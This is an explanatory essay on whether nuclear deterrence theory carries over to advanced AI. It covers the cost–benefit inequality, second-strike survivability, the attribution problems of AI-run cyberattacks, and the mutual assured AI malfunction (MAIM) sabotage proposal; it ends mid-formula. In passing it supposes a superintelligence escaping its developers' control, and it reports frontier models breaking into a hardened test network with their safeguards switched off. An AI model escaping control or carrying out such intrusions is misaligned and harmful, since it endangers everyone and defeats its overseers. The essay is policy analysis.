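# Nuclear deterrence as an analogy for advanced AI: where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

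## How nuclear deterrence works and what is compared with it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of keeping other states from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it through most of the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still do. In the past few years, politicians, technology executives and strategists have compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. Some also expect rival powers to restrain each other over AI, much as the nuclear powers have over nuclear weapons. That expectation is based on an explanation of why nuclear weapons have had this effect.

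### What makes a threat work

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect that acting will do it more harm than good, or will fail. In a 2008 history of deterrence research for RAND, the American think tank where much of the theory began, Austin Long finds the idea in the work of the ancient Greek historian Thucydides. Nuclear weapons made it central to strategy. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars, but from then on would be to avert them.

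Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as a fortified border does. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, without blocking the attack itself. Denial looked unpromising against intercontinental nuclear missiles for most of the Cold War, because a defence that lets through even a few warheads has failed. Nuclear deterrence therefore came to rely largely on punishment.

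A threat of punishment needs capability, communication and credibility. Capability is the means to do the harm. Communication means the opponent knows which act will bring on the harm, and states have failed at this. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech that seemed to place South Korea outside American interests, and North Korea invaded that June. In July 1990 the American ambassador in Baghdad seemed to play down her country's interest in Iraq's quarrel with Kuwait, and Iraq invaded within days. Long thinks both statements were vague enough to weaken deterrence, though he does not read either as permission to invade.

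Credibility is harder to establish. Few people doubt that a state would retaliate for an attack on its own cities. But the United States had also promised to defend Western Europe, and once Soviet missiles could reach Washington, people could reasonably doubt that an American president would sacrifice American cities for Berlin. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was to leave something to chance. The president need not promise to do anything suicidal, because the risk that a fight over Berlin might slip out of everyone's control is enough. Schelling also insisted on reassurance, which people tend to forget. The opponent must believe that it will be spared if it holds back, or it has no reason to comply.

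### The condition in numbers

A simple inequality holds most of this together. A threat deters an attack when

p × C > B

where p is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the defender will respond, C is what the response would cost the attacker, and B is what the attacker hopes to gain.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker stands to gain 10 but would lose 1,000 if the defender retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attacker thinks the defender is probably bluffing and puts the chance of retaliation at only 5%. Its expected loss is still 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, five times the gain, so it does not attack. The expected loss would equal the gain only if the chance of retaliation fell to 1%.

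Suppose the punishment is milder, such as sanctions or the loss of a few air bases, with a cost of 20. If the attacker sees a 5% chance of a response, the expected cost is 1, and the attack goes ahead. To stop it, the defender would have to convince the attacker that a response was more likely than not. A nuclear threat can therefore work even when it is doubtful, because C is so large that p can be small. A threat of moderate harm needs a much higher p. Anyone who proposes a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in another field should estimate both C and p.

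### Surviving the first blow

The inequality assumes that the defender will still be able to retaliate after an attack. Many eminent people in the 1950s assumed this too, and Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A journalist had remarked that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it. Even with ten times that chance, and C still at 1,000, the expected cost of attacking is 0.01, too low to deter the enemy.

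Hence his distinction between a force that can strike first and a force that can strike second. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that such a force must clear. It must

- operate in peacetime, year after year, at a bearable price and without accidents;
- survive the attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and get the order through;
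- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- penetrate the air defences;
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Deterrence fails if it fails at any one hurdle, and the attacker may choose which hurdle to work on. He concluded that deterrence was feasible but took sustained and expensive effort.

States have since made that effort in different ways. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that no single attack can destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

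All these arrangements depend on how many weapons would survive an enemy's first strike, so reducing weapons can increase the danger, contrary to ordinary disarmament advice. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1960) gives the example of a treaty that limits both sides' missiles. If the limit is so low that a surprise attack could destroy nearly all of one side's missiles, the attack becomes more tempting than it would be under a higher limit.

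When both sides have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after being struck first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). The United States and the Soviet Union were in it whatever their planners preferred, but strategists disagree about whether anyone ever adopted it as a plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* explains that MAD requires only enough warheads after a surprise attack to destroy the opponent's cities and civilian industry. The American military wanted more options than that, and General Russell Dougherty, who once led its bomber and missile command, doubted that the armed forces had ever endorsed the doctrine.

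The political scientist Robert Jervis, in his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gave three reasons why this condition should produce caution. The destruction would be enormous, neither side would escape it, and it could happen within days or hours. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but it made sense for them to fight because yielding to Hitler would have been worse. An all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off than if they had yielded. It could also be over so fast that neither side could count on having time to bargain once the fighting had begun.

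Jervis was answering John Mueller, who held that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace. Mueller argued that modern conventional war was frightening enough to keep the peace, since a jump from the fiftieth floor may be more terrifying than a jump from the fifth, but people who like their lives avoid both. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated countries of 1945 had survived, and many went on to prosper. He added that a conventional attacker can hope for a quick win, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. Jervis's argument is stronger, though no one can rerun the Cold War without the bomb to check. He conceded to Mueller that nuclear weapons matter because of their political effects, not the physics of the explosion. A different technology could therefore in principle have the same effects, provided that it threatened destruction as great, as mutual and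 as quick.

Even then, the protection would have gaps. Soviet and Chinese troops skirmished on their common border when both countries had nuclear weapons, and in 1973 Syria, which had none, nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights.

### When fear itself is the danger

Two states that both prefer peace can still go to war if each thinks the other is about to attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how this might happen between two rational players who both understand their situation. One side fears an attack, the other fears that this fear may lead the first to strike, and a small initial probability of war may multiply. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure to strike first, because neither side would gain much by doing so.

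Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, showed how to measure it. In Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, the choice is between striking and waiting, and waiting is not safe, because the other side may strike. This corrects the simple inequality, which compares an attack with an undisturbed peace. Ellsberg defined a "critical risk", the likelihood of an enemy strike at which a state would be indifferent between waiting and striking. If one measures losses against peace, it works out as

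critical risk = loss from striking first ÷ loss from being struck first

Suppose that a state would lose 20 by striking first, because the enemy's forces are exposed and could retaliate only weakly, and would lose 100 if it were struck first. The critical risk is 20%, and a faulty radar report might be enough to push a government's estimate of the risk of attack above that. If the enemy puts its missiles in submarines, so that even a successful first strike would bring retaliation and a loss of 90, the critical risk rises to 90% and the state can wait out nearly any alarm.

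Ellsberg applied this to a proposal of the time to station unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy such missiles at the outset, so the missiles would add almost nothing to Soviet losses if the Soviets struck first. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If the Soviet loss from being struck first rises from 100 to 160 and the loss from striking first stays at 20, the Soviet critical risk drops from 20% to 12.5%. The added missiles would therefore make a Soviet attack on the United States more likely.

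### Using a weapon and acquiring one

Nearly all of this theory concerns the use of weapons that states already own. It applies poorly to stopping a state from acquiring them.

Strategists distinguish deterrence, which means persuading an opponent to leave things as they are, from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to change course. They generally think compellence is harder. Long connects this with experiments in behavioural economics in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them when they face a loss. A government that must abandon a half-finished weapons programme faces such a loss.

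The quantities in the inequality also change when the aim is to deter a weapons programme rather than an attack. A programme takes years of construction and research, much of it secret, so there is no obvious moment to carry out the punishment, as there is after an attack. The gain, B, is also larger, since a state that succeeds is protected by the weapon for decades. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, after four years in which only the United States had any. Governments that want to prevent acquisition have mostly used other tools, including preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have, and the non-proliferation treaty, under which most states have renounced the bomb.

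### What in AI stands in for the bomb

No single component of advanced AI corresponds to a warhead. A developer needs compute, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips, and skilled people who know how to turn chips and data into a working model. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of the necessary compute, but that no government has a monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

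Nuclear deterrence has many parts, so people who liken AI to nuclear weapons may mean different things. People tend to confuse three comparisons in particular.

One comparison treats AI as a weapon. A state or terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and the question is whether fear of retaliation would deter the attacker. This question is about the use of AI, and deterrence theory applies to it most directly.

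Another comparison treats an AI project as a bomb programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples: in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has a name modelled on MAD, but it belongs with this comparison because it concerns acquisition. Under this proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

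The remaining comparison is between the AI industry and the nuclear industry, with its power stations, licences and inspectors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI counterpart to the American nuclear regulator, and the UN secretary-general António Guterres has proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. This comparison has little to do with deterrence and more to do with incentives. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects that companies can make far more money from AI than from nuclear weapons, which pushes them to hurry and neglect safety.

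Arguments about AI deterrence can go wrong by starting with one comparison and ending with another. For example, someone might argue that AI is as dangerous as the bomb and that the threat of mutual destruction has kept the peace between nuclear powers, so rival superintelligence projects will restrain one another. But the Cold War example involves arsenals that both sides had and neither could remove, whereas nobody has finished the race to superintelligence. The conclusion may still be true, but the Cold War is poor evidence for it.

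### Who draws on the comparison, and who objects

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the scholarship, covering 43 works. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out works that engaged too superficially with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons.

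The works fall into four groups. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at international control. Others deal with international security and strategy, including MAIM. A large group discusses institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is both the most common model and the most frequently criticised institution. The newest group looks at domestic safety regulation and borrows from the licensing of nuclear power.

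Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as stability and the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another. It also supplies warnings, such as the one Toby Ord drew from his study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He rejected plans that delay AI safety work until just before the breakthrough, because rivals would be close behind. The comparison also supplies policy ideas that would otherwise sound absurd. In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

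This finding is persuasive within its limits, but Hatz's selection criteria favor it. Scholars who look for lessons in nuclear history usually find some, and the criteria exclude writers who only explain why there are none. The finding is also modest, because a concept from nuclear strategy can be useful by showing that AI does not behave like nuclear weapons. Usefulness of that kind gives no reason to expect AI rivals to deter each other.

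The comparison was widespread outside universities in 2026. Gibbons finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. The columnist Andreas Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommended using Cold War thinking to understand the AI threat. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, asked why the leading figures in AI use the comparison so often, and argued that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

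Critics object to the comparison for different reasons. Gibbons thinks it usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether presidents or chief executives, but that it is misdirecting policy. She cites a critique in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. *Today's AI Threat*, an earlier essay from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, rejects the picture of a sudden, all-or-nothing blow and instead proposes a comparison with nuclear winter, a slow and uncertain cascade of damage through global systems. If that is right, AI lacks the speed that Jervis thought essential to the caution of the nuclear powers.

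Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear weapons have many similarities, including catastrophic risk and great-power rivalry, but think the differences matter more, especially the number of firms and countries developing AI. They would put less effort into keeping the technology from rivals and more into limiting how states use it. As a precedent, they cite Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge not to steal intellectual property by hacking, made when neither could have stopped the other from acquiring the ability to hack.

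## Deterring attacks carried out with AI

The 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi limited how two states would use a capability that both had. Even without a pledge, if every major power has capable AI, fear of retaliation may keep each from using it against the others. This is the most literal version of the nuclear comparison. It is also the easiest to check, because attackers already use AI to break into computer networks.

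### From attack to retaliation

To deter attacks by threatening retaliation, a government must be able to detect an attack, identify the attacker and choose a response. Potential attackers must also believe that the government would retaliate.

Most of this is easy with a large missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the engines within about a minute, radar tracks the warheads, and the launch site usually reveals who owns the missiles. A missile launched from a submarine in mid-ocean is harder to trace, but only a handful of states have such submarines. Military planners prepared the response years ago, and the threat to retaliate is believable, at least when the attack is on the state's own cities.

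A cyberattack may go unnoticed for months. Russian intelligence officers were inside several US government networks for most of 2020 before a private security firm found them. AI agents, by contrast, currently try so many things so quickly that they set off alarms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers their activity easy to detect but warns that stealthier tools may follow, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Speed is already a problem for defenders. Some intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert that Greig (2026) describes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

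Even obvious damage from an AI attack may be mistaken for a technical fault, which is not a risk with a nuclear explosion. Outages in the autumn of 2026 disrupted Microsoft platforms and systems at several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of the trouble to technical faults, but the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

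Naming the attacker is harder still. Artex, the tool in the FBI alert, began as free software for testing a network's defences, and it can run on almost any language model. Both criminals and states use it. A Chinese engineer developed it, and attackers mostly pair it with Chinese models because these are cheap and rarely refuse, so a Chinese tool running a Chinese model is poor evidence of a Chinese attacker. Network addresses are not much better evidence, since attackers rent machines that harmless customers may use the following week. Investigators have also traditionally recognised hacking groups by human habits, such as working hours and favourite tricks, and an AI agent that carries out most of an attack probably leaves fewer signs of these.

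Attribution is still possible. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives two examples from October. Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for an attack that went through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' cloud systems. The security firm CrowdStrike tied another campaign to a group based in China. Neither attribution shows that the Chinese state ordered the attack. A government that wants to retaliate has to establish that, preferably with evidence it can show to allies.

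It is hard to deter AI-run cyberattacks by threatening to retaliate in kind, though that seems the natural response. A state can display a missile without weakening it, but if it reveals how it would get into a rival's power grid, the rival will fix the vulnerability, so the threat has to stay vague. Retaliation also harms some countries less than others. North Korea, which has few networked services, has much less to lose than South Korea. Capable AI makes secrecy less important, because a state that can find a new way in within a day has less need to hoard old ones, but its rival can use AI to look for the same vulnerabilities.

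The survival of the retaliatory force, which so worried Wohlstetter, is hardly an issue here, because a country whose banks are offline can still launch a cyberattack or a missile. The threat of retaliation is weak because C, the harm the response would do to the attacker, is too small and the response is too unlikely to come.

Experience has not made such threats more believable. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later, and Washington announced sanctions the month after that. The United States may have done more in secret, but other governments considering an attack cannot learn from a punishment they do not know about.

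### Why the sums come out differently

These difficulties can be included in the inequality p × C > B, where B is what the attacker hopes to gain. For a cyberattack, it helps to split p into the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker and the chance that it then responds. The numbers in the table are invented and use the same scale as the earlier example, where C was 1,000 for nuclear retaliation.

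| Attack and response | Chance of attribution | Chance of response | C | Expected cost | B | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of government data, answered with sanctions | 30% | 20% | 20 | 1.2 | 5 | No |
| The same, with certain attribution | 100% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 5 | No |
| The same, with a certain response once the victim names the attacker | 30% | 100% | 20 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| A long national blackout, answered with conventional force | 90% | 80% | 200 | 144 | 30 | Yes |
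| The same blackout, with a slight chance of a nuclear response | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 45 | 30 | Yes |

In the first row, the chance of punishment is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the expected punishment is 6% of 20, or 1.2, far below the gain of 5. With these numbers, perfect attribution would not be enough to deter the attack, although people often describe attribution as the central problem of cyber deterrence. Responding consistently would be enough, even with attribution as poor as before. Other numbers would give other results, but a government that can identify its attackers and usually does nothing will not deter many of them.

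The result is different for the blackout because every term on the left is larger. A government assigns far more investigators to an attack that has cut off power to millions of people than to the theft of one database. It is also under heavy pressure to respond and can justify a much harsher response.

Scholars of cyber deterrence have reached much the same view. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that the many failures to deter attacks on low-value targets are weak evidence about high-value ones, where the victim will do what is needed to identify and punish the attacker. Joseph Nye added that fear of punishment is only one restraint on states, alongside good defences, economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, and norms against certain targets. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett are more sceptical, and think deterrence is the wrong model for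 everyday intrusions because states are in constant contact on the same networks. They recommend continuously disrupting opponents instead, but still see a role for deterrence against attacks destructive enough to count as armed attacks.

Part of Lindsay's argument may become less true over time. Large, complicated attacks used to require large, skilled organisations, which kept the list of suspects short. If AI supplies the skill, more groups can attempt them, and attribution gets harder for the attacks against which deterrence had been strongest.

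### Nuclear threats against cyberattacks

Some governments have said that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its population or infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite similar remarks by American generals. They observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, although nobody has said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response, and they conclude that a vague threat can deter.

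That may be right, but an intact grid is weak evidence for it. States have little reason to black out America in peacetime, and doing so may be harder than it sounds. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, offers a suggestive contrast. A Russian cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers there in December 2015. But Ukraine was already fighting forces backed by Russia, so nuclear weapons are only one of several differences between the two cases. Hendrycks and Khoja also advocate mutual assured AI malfunction, which depends on vague threats of sabotage working too.

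Threatening a nuclear response to cyberattacks carries its own risks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he argues that this would lower the risk of miscalculation. It would also remove the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the grid. Whether to keep that threat depends on which danger is greater: a devastating cyberattack that it would have prevented, or a nuclear response to a cyberattack that the victim misread or blamed on the wrong state. Correct attribution matters more for a nuclear response than for sanctions, because a nuclear strike cannot be undone.

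Nuclear threats do not deter small attacks, because nobody would believe that a state would use nuclear weapons over stolen email. An attacker can keep each operation well below the level at which the threat becomes believable. In a related pattern that strategists call the stability–instability paradox, two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to harm each other in lesser ways.

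### The record of late 2026

Attackers behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" (quoted by Martin) in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were finding familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, and the agency had seen no new kinds. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had observed.

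On 5 December the FBI followed with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which said that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement organisations around the world since at least October. The title is misleading because the FBI was describing present-day tools. The bureau now writes "super intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence", a usage Skinner traces to an executive order of the Trump administration. According to The Hacker News, people still picked the targets and supervised the work in the campaigns documented so far.

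The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests, so its warning doesn't establish whether states or criminals were behind the campaigns. Evidence from the same months points to both. An earlier FBI alert, issued on 13 November and reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks for money on South Korean financial institutions, in which the thieves took personal data on about 67,000 people. The Chinese group that CrowdStrike described targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, which looks like espionage. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China stealing access to AI models and using it to run further thefts. That could be crime, state activity or officials earning money on the side.

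This counts against the literal version of the comparison, at least for less severe attacks. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and strong AI, yet neither country's capacity to retaliate stopped a group aligned with the Chinese state from attacking an American company's customers with AI agents. But the campaigns consisted mainly of theft and intrusion, which states have long tolerated from one another to some degree. They therefore don't show whether fear of retaliation would stop a state from using AI to shut down another's hospitals or power stations.

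On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an account of its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak point. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute spent five months building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from OpenAI, broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

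The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than it had intended. No human defenders were fighting back, and members of the public could not simply repeat the exercise. For deterrence, though, the price matters as much as the success rate. The inequality leaves out what the attacker spends, which used to include months of work by scarce experts. At $168, that spending no longer discourages anyone, so deterrence has to rely more on the threat of punishment.

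### Attackers who cannot be threatened, and defences that hold

Deterrence by punishment requires an attacker with something to lose. A state has territory, industry, armed forces and leaders who want to stay in power. Members of a criminal gang can lose their money or liberty, but only if the police can reach them, and many gangs live in countries that will not extradite them. A terrorist who expects to die has even less to lose. The victim can press the host government instead, but this works only if that government is able and willing to act.

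Attackers who aren't states are a bigger concern with AI than with nuclear weapons. No gang has ever built a nuclear bomb, but the FBI found that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complicated attacks on many targets at once. As capable models spread to such people, controls on access are needed more than threats. The problem is worst with a pathogen designed with AI. A state would have to fear the disease spreading back to its own population, but a group that wanted mass death would not care. Investigators might also need weeks just to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

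A more hopeful difference is that defence can work against software attacks. No existing shield could stop a large missile attack, but a software flaw can disappear for good once someone fixes it and users install the fix. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and repair flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Horne still expected many more incidents. His colleague David Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

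A cyber defence does not have to be perfect either. In the campaign that CrowdStrike described, the attackers planted malware at nine of more than 200 targets. Organisations can survive a failure rate below 5%, whereas a country whose missile defence let through nine of 200 warheads would lose nine cities.

Better defence also makes threats of punishment more effective, because it lowers the attacker's expected gain. In the data theft example, the expected punishment was 1.2 and the prize was 5. If patching cuts the chance of success to 20%, the expected gain falls to 1, which is less than the expected punishment, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. This is deterrence by denial, which nuclear strategists mostly had to do without. It is weaker when attempts take little effort, because someone who attacks 200 targets at once gets 200 chances at the prize and may be punished only once.

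### Whether parity would help

If retaliation restrains states at all, it should matter that both sides can retaliate. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation*, an interview recorded in June 2026, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might therefore be stabilising. He points out that atomic bombs were used in war only when one country had a monopoly on them, and argues that using them became too risky once other countries had them too. Mallaby put China about eight months behind the United States at the time.

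A state that is level with its rival has less reason to fear sudden domination, and so less reason to strike early. A rival that can answer in kind is also a less attractive target. But nuclear history gives only weak support to the argument that parity prevents attacks. The American monopoly made the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki possible, but the United States dropped the bombs because it was fighting a world war. It did not use the bomb again while its monopoly lasted, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

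Nuclear stability did not depend on equal arsenals. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads against thousands of American ones, but it still had a deterrent because a few surviving weapons could do unbearable damage. Two countries with equally good AI have no comparable deterrent unless each can do unbearable damage with it, and they might only be able to break into each other's networks.

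Parity may not last. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous, partly because competition over technology is so hard to predict. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that no advantage lasts long, since rivals copy it or find something better. That could be good news, because nobody stays ahead, but a government that expects to lose its advantage may be tempted to use it while it can.

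Mallaby also weakens his own case by doubting that the first country to reach the most powerful AI would gain much, because armies, ministries and companies take a long time to put a new model to use. If he is right, an American lead is less frightening than the atomic monopoly was, and parity would solve a smaller problem. He is more certain about a danger that parity would not remove. The progress that brought China level with the United States could also arm criminals everywhere, because Chinese developers have tended to publish the weights of their models.

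## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state falling behind in AI can try to catch up or to hold the leader back. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They hope that a state that expects sabotage will not try to gain sole possession of superintelligence. MAIM is the core of a wider strategy that also aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

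### The argument for MAIM

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument while answering critics. They begin with what a state could lose if only its rival had superintelligence. The rival would have superhuman scientists and engineers, and could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, and in their example American assurances would not comfort Russia.

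A state threatened by a rival's superintelligence project has a reason to stop the project even if it expects the rival to lose control, because a superintelligence that escapes its developers endangers everyone. Rivals had this kind of reason to stop a nuclear weapons programme only if they expected it to succeed, since a botched bomb project mainly endangers the people working on it.

The gap between the two states matters, not the level either has reached. Even a gap of a few months could widen abruptly once AI systems do AI research without human help, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call "intelligence recursion". Sam Altman has talked of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country six months behind would lack what used to be five years of progress.

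At least for now, rivals could sabotage a frontier AI project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that fixed these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors while doing so.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. The first is spying, which intelligence agencies already do. Next come covert tampering that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

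The proposal includes measures to limit escalation. Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke which response. They would put data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people, and would avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Over time, agreed inspections would supplement spying.

### A forecast and a piece of advice

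The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* expects MAIM to become "the default regime" and, in the same sentence, urges the United States to prepare for it. Evidence for the prediction does not necessarily support the recommendation, because states might well attack each other's data centres and the world might be worse for it.

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, both then at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM conceded the point in a comment on the essay and separated the two claims. The prediction is that AI projects happen to be easy to watch and cripple, and that states have good reason to take advantage of this. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even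 as technology makes them easier to protect. In December 2025, Oscar Delaney called the prediction "descriptive" MAIM and the recommendation "normative" MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

The recommendation asks a lot of governments. It means leaving one's most valuable technology exposed so that a rival can feel safe.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if a rival uses a weapon, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop the rival from developing one. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, though by the usual definition it is preventive attack.

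A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage would remove the danger that prompted it, while retaliation would save none of the cities already destroyed. The government making the threat also does not need a second-strike capability, provided it acts before the rival's AI can stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM works without attribution, since a builder that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it never learns who was responsible. That is true when the sabotage is meant to make the project fail, but if it is meant as a warning, the builder has to know who is warning it and about what.

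Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAD was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

There is a formal version of this contrast in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A nuclear attacker gains V if its first strike disarms the enemy, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and it pays I for the attempt in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if

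V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With I at 10, D at 1,000 and a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to exceed 9,100 to justify a strike, so both sides can hold back and survive. On the model's assumptions, holding back in the AI race offers no such safety. A leader that succeeds dominates its rivals completely, leaving none able to retaliate. If the leader loses control instead, a rival that stayed out of the race suffers the same disaster. Many strategists doubt that domination would be complete. If it would be, the race has no built-in penalty like nuclear retaliation, and MAIM is an attempt to create one deliberately.

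Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching device, and that MAIM has to last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. That reply is fair, but it means they can't use the long nuclear peace as evidence for MAIM.

### The builder's choice

Within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised an objection for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI programme or rivals wreck it, so it may as well go ahead with the programme.

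The force of this depends on a few quantities. Let q be the chance of successful sabotage, V the prize, C any punishment on top of the loss of the project, and K the investment. If giving up counts as zero, the builder races when

(1 − q)V − qC − K > 0

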